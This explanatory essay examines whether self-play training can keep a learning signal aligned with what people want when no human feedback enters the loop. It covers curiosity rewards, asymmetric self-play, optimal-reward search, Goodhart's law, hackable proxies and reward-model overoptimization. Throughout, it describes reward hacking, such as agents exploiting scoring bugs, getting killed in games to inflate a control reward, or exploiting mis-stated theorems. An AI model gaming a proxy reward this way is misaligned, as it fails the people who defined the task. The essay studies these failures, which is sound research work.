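# Can feedback in self-play stay aligned with what people want when no human signal is present?

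## What is a closed self-play loop, and what would aligned feedback mean in it?

Self-play is a way of training an AI system in which copies of the system, or different roles it takes on, supply its opponents, tasks or judge. The method became well known through board games. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play for language models, traces it from TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, to AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without records of human games. Researchers now apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can write their own exercises and mark their own answers. People can produce only limited data and corrections, so a system that generates its own experience can keep training without waiting for them. But then no one is there to notice if the system learns something other than what people want.

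### Policies, rewards and updates

Most self-play is a kind of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. *A Crash Course on Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which the agent acts on, such as a Go board. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number for how good the action was. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and a change to that rule is an update. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and an update adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

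The agent's goal is to maximise the total reward it can expect over time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write this as an expected discounted sum:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the randomness in the game and the policy. This expression reflects what people want from the agent only to the extent that the rewards do.

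For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or the whole answer, and the reward is a number assigned to the finished answer. In Go, the rules determine that number, but it is much less obvious where it should come from for an essay.

### Three forms of self-play

Zhang and colleagues define self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. In its oldest form, a player competes against its own copy. The rules determine the winner, training makes the winner's moves more likely, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the player.

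A newer form splits the work between a proposer (called a Challenger in some papers), which sets tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. Often a single model plays both roles. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) fits methods of this kind into one common objective, in which each method chooses its own reward for each role. *SPADE* describes one example, Self-Questioning Language Models, in which a model receives only a topic and writes its own problems. The proposer earns reward for problems that the solver solves sometimes but not always, and a majority vote over the solver's answers replaces an answer key.

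In the remaining form, the model judges itself. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had a model score its own outputs and then train on the resulting preferences. *J-Zero* (2026) combines all the roles. A Challenger writes tasks to lower the Judge's scores, a Solver tries to raise them, and the Judge trains alongside both.

Only the game against a copy fits Zhang and colleagues' definition. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses a wider definition that also includes "co-evolving counterparts", and the language-model literature now uses "self-play" in roughly this sense. The forms of self-play differ in where the reward comes from. A win at Go is a grounded reward because the agent cannot alter it by changing its own judgements. A score that a model gives its own essay is an intrinsic reward, computed only from the system's own states, outputs or judgements.

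### The observer outside the box

A closed loop is a training process that receives no new information from outside once it has started. Much of the vocabulary for asking what such a loop can achieve comes from *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a 2024 position paper by Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind. Schaul describes a closed system, with no inputs or outputs, that contains an agent that changes over time. An observer outside the system, the person or standard that defines the desired outcome, can assess the agent by watching it work or by testing a clone of it. Schaul calls the process self-improvement when the agent's outputs influence what it later learns from and its performance, as measured by the observer, keeps rising. "Socratic learning" is his name for the case where the agent both reads and writes language, so that its outputs can become its next inputs.

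The observer's verdict cannot enter the loop, because a closed system by definition has no inputs, and a verdict that reached the agent would be one. The learning signal must therefore come from a proxy inside the system, such as a reward function, a stored set of preferences or a critic (a component that scores the agent's work). The proxy's score, which drives the updates, is called the proxy reward.

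Actual projects are less closed than this. If a team dislikes the results of one run and rewrites the reward before the next, its judgment still influences training, but between runs rather than during one. Schaul calls the pure case the clearest end of a spectrum but not the most practical, and he expects that anyone building a superhuman system would keep checking it and would probably intervene.

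He argues that a closed system can master any ability the observer wants if it meets three conditions: feedback, coverage and scale. Scale, meaning enough memory and computing power, worries him least. Reinforcement learning has tended to work when given enough of both, and he treats any shortage as temporary.

Coverage is how many of the situations that matter to the observer appear in training. It is at risk because the agent produces its own data. A Go program that stops playing an opening also stops learning about it, and a language model that trains on its own writing may drift towards a few kinds of text. This narrowing is one form of collapse, a lasting fall in true performance or variety while training continues. Good feedback does not fix it, because even if the reward ranks the best behaviour highest, the agent may never try it.

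Feedback is what gives learning a direction. It has to carry enough information, which means that it should not be too rare, too noisy or too late. It also has to be aligned with the observer and stay so throughout. Schaul gives no formula for "aligned", but a remark he makes in passing comes close to one: a preferred behaviour never ranks below a dispreferred one. Write U for the observer's assessment, which the agent never sees, and R for the proxy reward. Feedback is then aligned if, for any two behaviours a and b that the agent might produce,

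U(a) > U(b) implies R(a) ≥ R(b).

A reward that gives every behaviour the same number passes this test, but the agent learns nothing from it, so Schaul also requires feedback to be informative. The words "might produce" make the test harder to meet, because the set of behaviours an agent might produce changes as it becomes more skilful. A reward that ranks a beginner's attempts correctly may misrank the strange things an expert can do. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving the desired outcome, or while making that outcome worse, and it has its own formal theory.

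### Why the loop cannot repair its own feedback

Schaul writes that "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself." A Go program that adopts a bad opening loses games, the losses lower its reward, and the updates steer it away from that opening. But the updates change only the policy, not how the reward is calculated. If a mistake in the scoring code makes one corner of the board count double, the agent will learn to fight for that corner, and the training curve will climb just as it would if the agent were getting better at Go. Playing against a copy of itself doesn't prevent this, because the copy learns from the same faulty score.

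*J-Zero* trains the Judge as well as the Solver, on the ground that the Solver can learn nothing more from a frozen Judge once it has mastered every distinction the Judge can draw. Training the Judge may well raise the limit on what the Solver can learn. But some signal must then determine which changes to the Judge count as improvements, and in a closed loop that signal is internal too. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls a loop "epistemically closed" to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. In such a loop, the system's agreement with itself increasingly replaces outside correction.

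Schaul thought in 2024 that none of the standard ways of training language models had feedback good enough for a closed loop. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text but matches its later uses poorly. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but collecting them from people opens the loop. A learned reward model, a network that imitates these preferences, closes the loop again, but it makes errors that the agent can exploit.

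### An agent that proves theorems

In Schaul's worked example, an agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The closed system also contains a verifier, a program that checks answers by a fixed procedure. The verifier could be Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The system starts with a collection C of theorems and conjectures and an empty list L for lemmas, the smaller results used in bigger proofs. The agent earns +1 for each verified new proof of a statement in C.

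The observer wants something much narrower, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers occur. The observer's score is 0 until the agent finds a proof and 1 afterwards.

In a run, the agent would write a candidate proof of some statement in C, and Lean would accept or reject it. If Lean accepts the proof, the agent gets its point, and the update makes that sort of reasoning more likely. The agent can also formulate lemmas and add them to L. It gets no points for these, so they help only by making later proofs in C easier. Schaul supposes that over time the agent learns to break theorems into reusable pieces and can prove a growing share of C. At some point the verified results include the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

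The +1 is a proxy for the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and an agent could collect a thousand points while the observer's score stays at 0. Taken literally, the reward even fails the ranking condition, because proving two easy theorems earns 2 points and proving the Riemann hypothesis earns 1. The example still works if C is finite and includes the hypothesis, and each statement earns a point only once, because the easy points then run out and the remaining reward lies in the hard problems. But "verified new proof" could also cover a slightly altered proof of an old theorem, in which case the agent might never get to the hard problems.

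Schaul has good reason to say, in a footnote, that mathematics sidesteps most of the challenge of feedback. When a model grades essays, a high score can be wrong, and an agent can get better at earning wrong scores. A sound verifier rewards only valid proofs throughout training, although the proxy can still steer the agent toward the wrong theorems. Because mathematics avoids most of the problem, Schaul warns that it is not a fully representative example.

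Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement says what they meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. This mistake does little harm because a false statement has no proof, but a mistake that made a hard statement easy would let the agent earn a reward without solving the intended problem. Verifiers can also have bugs. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's core and other proof checkers in 2026, although he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to.

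On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found working with the AI model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The result resembles the ending of Schaul's story, but it was reached differently. Alpöge's letter about the work, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes him and Claude searching together, with Alpöge guiding the search to the right setting before Claude pulled ahead. The letter's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced. Because outside information was coming in throughout, the proof is strong evidence that a verifier is useful but hardly any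 evidence about what a closed system could do.

It also took people some work to get the yes-or-no answer that Schaul's observer gets without any work. Dozens of people compiled the code. The communities used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge had proved was Mathlib's own expert-vetted statement, and they ran the proof through several checkers.

### No human signal, or no human input?

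Papers on self-play often advertise "zero data" or an absence of human supervision. Such phrases describe what happens once the loop is running, and people may have put in a great deal before that. AlphaZero began with little more than the rules of its games. A language model begins with an enormous stock of human writing, and if it can tell a clear answer from a muddled one, it owes much of that ability to the people who wrote the text. With no human signal during training, human input can still enter through:

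- the rules of the game, including what counts as winning
- the verifier, together with the formal statements and libraries it relies on
- the pretraining text, from which a language model gets its knowledge and much of its standard for a good answer
- the prompts, even one that only names a topic, and any starting collection of problems such as Schaul's C
- a learned reward model, which carries old human preferences into a run where nobody is giving new ones
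- the choice of when to stop, which decides which version of the agent people end up with

All but the last of these happen at set-up, where Schaul places the burden. The agent learns nothing from being stopped. But a team that saves many versions and keeps its favourite is applying its own judgement to the result, and if training resumes from that version, the loop was not closed.

Some developers leave the loop open on purpose. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that is self-improving but, in the paper's terms, not autonomous. The company's model supplies the experience and acts as its own teacher, while an outside model diagnoses the failures, engineers repair faults elsewhere in the system, and a person approves each new version. The stated reason is that a model that diagnosed its own failures would reinforce its errors.

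Researchers disagree about whether a closed loop can ever get beyond what people put into it. Schaul proposes meeting the feedback and coverage conditions with many narrow language games, and thinks that once those conditions hold, only resources limit the improvement. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that a loop that only reworks the model's own outputs is a "closed amplifier" and that every genuine gain needs information from outside.

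AlphaZero is only an apparent counterexample to the amplifier argument, because the rules of chess already determine, in principle, the value of every position. The program reached superhuman play from a few pages of rules because self-play supplied the computation it lacked. A theorem prover with a verifier is in the same position. The amplifier argument is much stronger where the model writes both the questions and the answer key, and stronger still for facts that no rule implies, such as what a particular customer hopes for. Most human wishes are facts of this kind. A closed loop can work out the consequences of the information it starts with about those wishes, but it cannot learn of a wish that nobody recorded or find out that people have changed their minds.

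## Where can a reward come from when no person supplies one?

The specification problem is that, before a closed loop starts, its designer has to choose a reward that the system can compute for itself and that rises only when the observer would be better pleased, however skilled the agent becomes. For example, a designer who wants a model to write helpful explanations can't code helpfulness directly, because it depends on readers outside the loop. The designer can instead reward length, or a high grade from another copy of the model, and hope that it rises and falls with helpfulness.

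Researchers have tried a good many such quantities.

| Source of reward | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Game result | Whether the agent won under the rules | Anything people value that the rules do not score |
| Novelty | How rarely the agent has met a situation | Whether the situation matters or has anything to teach |
| Learning progress | How much the agent's predictions have improved | Whether the knowledge is worth having |
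| Control over the environment | How much of the scene the agent's actions affect | Whether the effects are good ones |
| Solver failure rate | How hard a self-made task is for the solver | Whether the task is possible, well posed or useful |
| Self-agreement | How many of the model's attempts give the same answer | Whether that answer is true |
| Self-judgement | The grade the model gives its own work | Mistakes that the writer and the grader share |
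| Program check | Whether the output passes a fixed test | Everything the test does not cover |

The game result and the program check are grounded rewards, while self-agreement and self-judgement depend entirely on the model's own outputs. Novelty, learning progress and control lie in between, because the environment determines what happens but the agent's past experience or internal model determines how much reward the agent gets for it.

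These in-between rewards come from research on intrinsic motivation, which tries to keep agents exploring when task rewards are rare. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) write the usual reward as a sum, r = r_task + β·r_intrinsic, where β weights the intrinsic part. Without a task reward, only the intrinsic part guides learning.

### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Curiosity in the technical sense needs a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. In the earliest version, the reward was the size of the model's error:

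r = ‖prediction − what happened‖

An agent trained on this reward seeks out situations that its model predicts badly. As the model trains on them, its errors shrink and the agent moves on. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described this as the controller getting bored. He also pointed out that the scheme fails in a partly random world, where some errors never shrink.

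Suppose an agent is rewarded for prediction error and can flip a fair coin that gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, so the error is 0.5 on every flip. An unfamiliar light switch may start with the same error, but the error falls to zero after a few tries as the model learns how the switch works. The agent therefore abandons the switch and keeps flipping the coin. A television showing static has the same effect with thousands of pixels, so researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

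*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a test that added a TV to a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in long enough runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

Only prediction errors that come from a lack of experience are worth seeking out, but errors can persist for other reasons, even without true randomness. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists three: the model may lack information it needs, the network may be too limited for the pattern, or training may fail to find a good fit. A perfectly regular video that was too complicated for the network could hold the agent's attention just as static does.

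An agent can also be rewarded for visiting states it has rarely been in, which requires counting visits but no prediction. A common bonus is α/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in a state and α sets the scale, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. The designer has to decide what counts as a state. If a state is the agent's position, the bonus fades while the agent stays in front of a TV showing static, but if it is the image on the agent's camera, every frame of static is a new state and earns the full bonus.

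### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber's answer was to reward improvement in the predictions. In its simplest form, the reward is the error before an update minus the error after it:

r = e_before − e_after

The model's error on the coin is 0.5 both before and after practice, so flipping it earns nothing. If practice cuts the error on the light switch from 0.5 to 0.3, the agent earns 0.2, but that reward disappears once the model has learned the switch. In Schmidhuber's test, an agent moved around a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random, and its model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) later generalised the idea to an agent that stores everything it has observed and earns reward for each bit it saves by finding a shorter description. A dark room and a screen of white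 noise are equally boring to this agent, because it can't find a shorter description of either.

Progress is harder to measure than it looks from the formula. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a 30-by-30 grid in which half the cells show a fixed pattern of 200 pixels and the other half show fresh static at every visit. Even the best possible prediction of the static has an error of about 7.07. Agents started on the noisy side and explored for 35,000 steps. The researchers then measured the world model's average error on the learnable half. Their results include two versions of random network distillation, which gives a novelty bonus based on how badly one network imitates a second, fixed network.

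| Reward during exploration | Final error on learnable cells (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, fed the image | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, fed the position | 2.22 |
| Current error minus a learned noise floor | 1.86 |

Learning progress did far better than raw prediction error but still did worse than random moves. Random moves are a strong baseline here because the grid has no obstacles, so an agent moving at random soon reaches the learnable half. But the formula is also flawed because it compares errors on a single observation. Hou and colleagues prove that a reward based on a single earlier version of the model can be negative even when the model has learned something.

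Both papers deal with this by training a second network to predict errors. In Bhaskara and Wang's version, that network estimates the error that will remain after learning ends, and the agent's reward is the current error minus that estimate. Hou and colleagues instead estimate the error that the previous model would have made, and reward the agent for improving on it. They tested this in Mountain Car, a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and returned random readings. The share of the state space that their agent covered fell from 76.5% without the noise to 67.0% with it. For a rival method that tries to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect, coverage fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also describes how that method fails when the agent can trigger the noise. Without noise,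 however, four of the six rival methods covered more of the state space than Hou and colleagues' agent did.

Rewarding learning progress is a reasonable answer to the noisy TV problem, provided that the system estimates progress well, but it doesn't steer the agent towards what the observer cares about. A household robot would get as much reward for learning how plates break as for learning how to wash them, if both were equally easy to learn. Schmidhuber openly assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with outside tasks, "ignoring the possibility that curiosity may actually be harmful."

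### Rewarding control

Another intrinsic reward depends on how much of the world the agent can influence. *Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from the way infants discover that they can make things move. In the video game Breakout, a player controls a bar directly and controls the ball indirectly by hitting it with the bar.

To measure this, they divide the screen into a four-by-four grid. One network looks at two successive frames and works out which action the agent took, and the squares it relies on are those under direct control. Another network predicts each square from the squares in the previous frame, which lets the system trace control from the bar to the ball. Adding up direct and indirect control, with less weight on older actions, gives a total gₜ for each square. The reward is the change in control across the whole screen:

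rₜ = Σ(gₜ − gₜ₋₁)

Song and colleagues trained agents on 18 Atari games with the displayed score hidden, then evaluated them using the real scores. The agents clearly beat professional human players in seven games and came close in two. They also clearly beat agents trained on the real score in eight games and came close in two. The paper calls this human-level play, which is too strong a description because the agents fell short of the professionals in half the games. The result is still striking, since the reward contained no information about the score.

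Some games flash the whole screen for a few seconds when the player dies. The agent is then rewarded as if it controlled everything on the screen, so it has an incentive to get itself killed. Games in which the agent can move the camera cause a similar problem, because every square then changes in response to its actions.

Song and colleagues also concede that if someone reversed a game's scoring, their agent would probably do worse than one that moved at random. The agent's training would be the same. Control matched the score in the original games because their designers had given points for hitting things and staying alive, so the alignment came from the people who made the games.

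### Alice, Bob and the price of a task

Curiosity and control rewards apply to a single learner. In a proposer–solver loop, the system needs a reward for setting good tasks, and Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, derived one from time alone. Their agent has two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for t_A steps and then stops. In one version the environment resets, and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped. In the other, Bob takes over where Alice stopped and has to undo what Alice did. Bob takes t_B steps and loses reward for each of them:

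R_B = −γt_B

Here γ only scales the reward and is not the discount factor. Alice's reward needs more care. If it were simply γt_B, Alice could do well by wandering as far as possible, since a long journey takes anyone a long time. Subtracting t_A leaves only the extra time that Bob needed. Alice gets zero, rather than a penalty, if Bob is faster:

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

An episode has a limit of t_Max steps. If Bob runs out of time, the rule sets t_B to t_Max − t_A.

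One set of experiments used a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door. Episodes were limited to t_Max = 80 steps, and rewards were scaled by γ = 0.1. Suppose Alice opens the door in 10 steps and Bob takes 25. Alice earns 0.1 × (25 − 10) = 1.5, and Bob gets −0.1 × 25 = −2.5. Once Bob can open the door in 10 steps, Alice earns nothing from that task and has to find another to earn a reward.

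If Bob fails the 10-step task, his time counts as 70, so Alice gets 6 and Bob gets −7. If Alice had spent 30 steps on a task that Bob failed, his time would count as 50 and she would get 2. At 40 steps she would get nothing. When Bob fails, Alice's reward is γ max(0, t_Max − 2t_A), so she gets the most reward from the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do.

The reward alone does not discourage impossible tasks, since Alice would get the most reward by quickly setting a task that Bob can't do. The requirement that she set each task by doing it herself prevents this. If the environment resets exactly and the same actions always have the same effects, Bob can succeed by copying her moves.

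The version in which Bob undoes Alice's work has a weaker guarantee, because an action that was quick to do and slow to undo would earn Alice reward no matter how good Bob became. A language model that only writes out a problem has no such guarantee, since it can pose a problem without solving it.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues show that, in a simple enough world, Bob can get from any state to any other as fast as possible if neither policy can improve while the other stays fixed. They assume a finite number of states, actions with predictable effects, policies with a separate table entry for every choice, and starting points that cover the whole world. Under these conditions, Alice must be earning zero reward, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could still speed up. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never set, Alice could earn more by setting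 it and taking the fastest route, so Alice's policy could still improve.

Real training adjusts policies in small steps and gives no such assurance. Alice's reward encourages her to find one thing that is hard for Bob rather than the whole range of hard things. In an experiment with a simulated swimming worm, Alice developed a bias toward one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way.

The worm's real task was to eat green apples, worth +1 each, and avoid red bombs, worth −1 each. Neither was present during self-play. Self-play made the worm a better swimmer, so it learned the task faster, but it needed the task's own reward to learn to tell apples from bombs. Even if Bob could reach every state, he could not learn from the game with Alice which ones people wanted him to reach.

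### Choosing a reward by its results

Someone might hope to get round the designer's guesswork by letting a search find the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define what such a search would look for. It needs a learning agent A, a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that gives a number to the agent's whole lifetime h. The optimal reward is

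r* = the candidate r that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the lifetime of agent A when it learns from r, and E averages over environments and chance. During its lifetime the agent learns only from r. An outer search compares the lifetimes and keeps the reward that gave the highest fitness. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, put this in terms of a designer who has one reward for evaluating the agent and must choose another to build into it.

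The experiments show that a designer can do better by building in a reward that differs from the fitness measure. In one experiment, fitness counted the time steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Among 3,240 candidate rewards, the best included a small penalty for thirst. Rewards that favored quenching thirst too strongly did badly, because the agent kept drinking and ate too little.

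Singh, Lewis and colleagues report a more extreme case in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps in a small grid with three corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, where the bird cannot see it from a distance. Each time the bird eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. On average, birds rewarded only for eating ate about 1.1 worms, birds that moved at random ate about 60.5, and birds given the best reward ate 408.7. That reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the bird had not done recently. The bird's world model wrongly predicted food where the bird had eaten before, so a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck, and rewarding exploration made up for this error.

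This reward fails the ranking test for aligned feedback. A bird that ate one worm and then walked into the same wall for the rest of its life would have higher fitness than a bird that explored constantly but never ate, yet it would earn far less reward. This misranking doesn't matter here because the birds that learn from this reward end up doing neither. A reward that misranks some behaviour can still be the best one for a particular learner.

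This mostly moves the specification problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to choose F. If a program inside the loop computes F, it is just another proxy. If the observer supplies F instead, the loop is no longer closed, and the observer has to make a great many judgements. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards and averaged fitness over 200 environments, which comes to more than ten million lifetimes. No person could assess that many, so F had to be something a computer could count, such as food eaten. No one had to choose the fitness measure in natural selection, but there was also no observer whose wishes it could fail to meet.

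Searching for a reward is still useful when the desired outcome is easy to measure but hard to reach. A designer can often recognise a good result without knowing which steps lead to it, and the search can turn a rare or late measure of success into a reward that an agent can learn from. This does little to produce helpful explanations, because helpfulness is hard to measure.

The optimal reward also depends on the agent, so a reward that suits a system now may not suit it once it has improved. Singh and colleagues say that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations, and they cite an economic analysis in which an agent that fully understood the world would do best with fitness as its goal. A bird that learned to work out where the worm could be would need an exploration bonus much less, and the same bonus might then keep it wandering when it should be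 eating.

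## Why does a reward that starts out accurate go wrong under training?

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It goes back to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with exams. Students who know more usually get better marks, but students under enough pressure may cheat, which raises their marks but not their knowledge. The exam hasn't changed, but it measured knowledge well when students didn't cheat, and the pressure changed how they behave.

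Training puts this kind of pressure on a proxy reward. Updates favour behaviour that the proxy overrates as well as behaviour that is good.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the adage into a definition. Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the agent has two available policies, π and π′, such that

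J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such switch exists, the pair of rewards is unhackable. This is the ranking condition for aligned feedback, applied to whole policies instead of single behaviours.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. People value each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, a robot that either cleans a room or leaves it can't raise the proxy while lowering the total value to people, because any proxy gain is worth at least 1 point and ignoring the kitchen loses at most 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, which people value more.

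Now suppose the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic on half the days and does nothing else, it averages 0.5 on both rewards. If it cleans only the kitchen, every day, it gets 0 on the two-room proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy is therefore hackable for this robot, although it was safe for the first one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless the proxy meets one of those two conditions, some small change in these frequencies raises its sum and lowers the true reward's. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't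 prevent this, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

The result is different for a finite list of policies, where an imperfect but unhackable proxy almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. A neural network with billions of adjustable weights is much closer to the first case.

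Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict. A policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, though no one expects a dishwashing robot to find such a policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. Whether that happens depends on the kind of errors in the proxy.

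### Half the gain, or almost none

Suppose a proxy score equals an answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average quality of answers with score s:

average quality = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

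With equal variances this is s/2. If a model writes 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its score will average about 4.6 and its quality about 2.3. Half of the apparent gain is error, but the answer is still better than a random one, and picking from a million answers would improve it further. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, because quality keeps rising even though its correlation with the score fades among the highest scores.

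When a reward's errors are normally distributed, the same share of any gain in score reflects real improvement, however high the score. Such errors therefore can't explain a reward that works at first and later does harm.

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the probability that the error exceeds x is now 1/x² for every x above 1.

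| Answers selected | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 3 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
| Score above 10 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| Score above 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With normal errors, a score above 100 would practically never occur, but an answer that did earn one would be superb. About 1 in 10,000 answers scores that high when the errors are heavy-tailed, almost always because of a huge error on an ordinary answer. Mild selection then still improves average quality, but the improvement disappears as selection gets harder. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to the average for unselected answers as the threshold rises.

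Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a worse case, in which the largest errors fall mainly on the poorest answers and selection drives quality down to its minimum.

How a proxy's errors are distributed across answers matters more than how large they are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy adding the same constant to every score gets every score wrong but still picks the best answer.

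### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Training can make results worse even when the reward has no rare, extreme errors. Suppose a model writes explanations with accuracy x and polish y, and its limited capacity means 2x + y can't exceed 2. The observer cares only about accuracy, but the proxy reward is x + y.

Training starts with accuracy and polish both at 0. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to raise both equally, and this works until each reaches 2/3 and the capacity runs out. From then on, each unit of accuracy the model gives up makes room for two more units of polish, so the proxy keeps climbing, from 4/3 to 2, while accuracy falls from 2/3 back to 0. The proxy rewards accuracy throughout, and training on it reduces accuracy only once the capacity limit forces a trade-off with polish.

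Karwowski and colleagues show that, in reinforcement learning generally, training on a proxy reward can first raise the true reward, which measures what people want, and then lower it. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first. The policy changes direction at each side it reaches, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

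In their experiments on small grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of cases. This happened less often when the angle between the rewards was small.

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping. The designer first sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

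sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's direction).

For the explanation writer, θ is 45 degrees and the proxy's length is √2, so the threshold is 1. The gain per unit of distance is above the threshold on the way up (1.41) and below it along the wall (0.45), so the rule stops training at the corner, where accuracy peaks.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to prevent a drop for every possible true reward within the angle θ. It also offers no protection if θ is too small. The researchers suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from the data behind the proxy. In a closed loop, the designer must choose θ beforehand.

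### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues had measured the rise and fall in language models a year earlier. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy while the gold model scored the results.

They tracked how far the language model had moved using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new probability P(x) of each output with the old probability Q(x):

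KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Let d be the square root of this number. The gold score followed d(α − βd) when the best of n answers was picked and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Proxies with more parameters or more training data did better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

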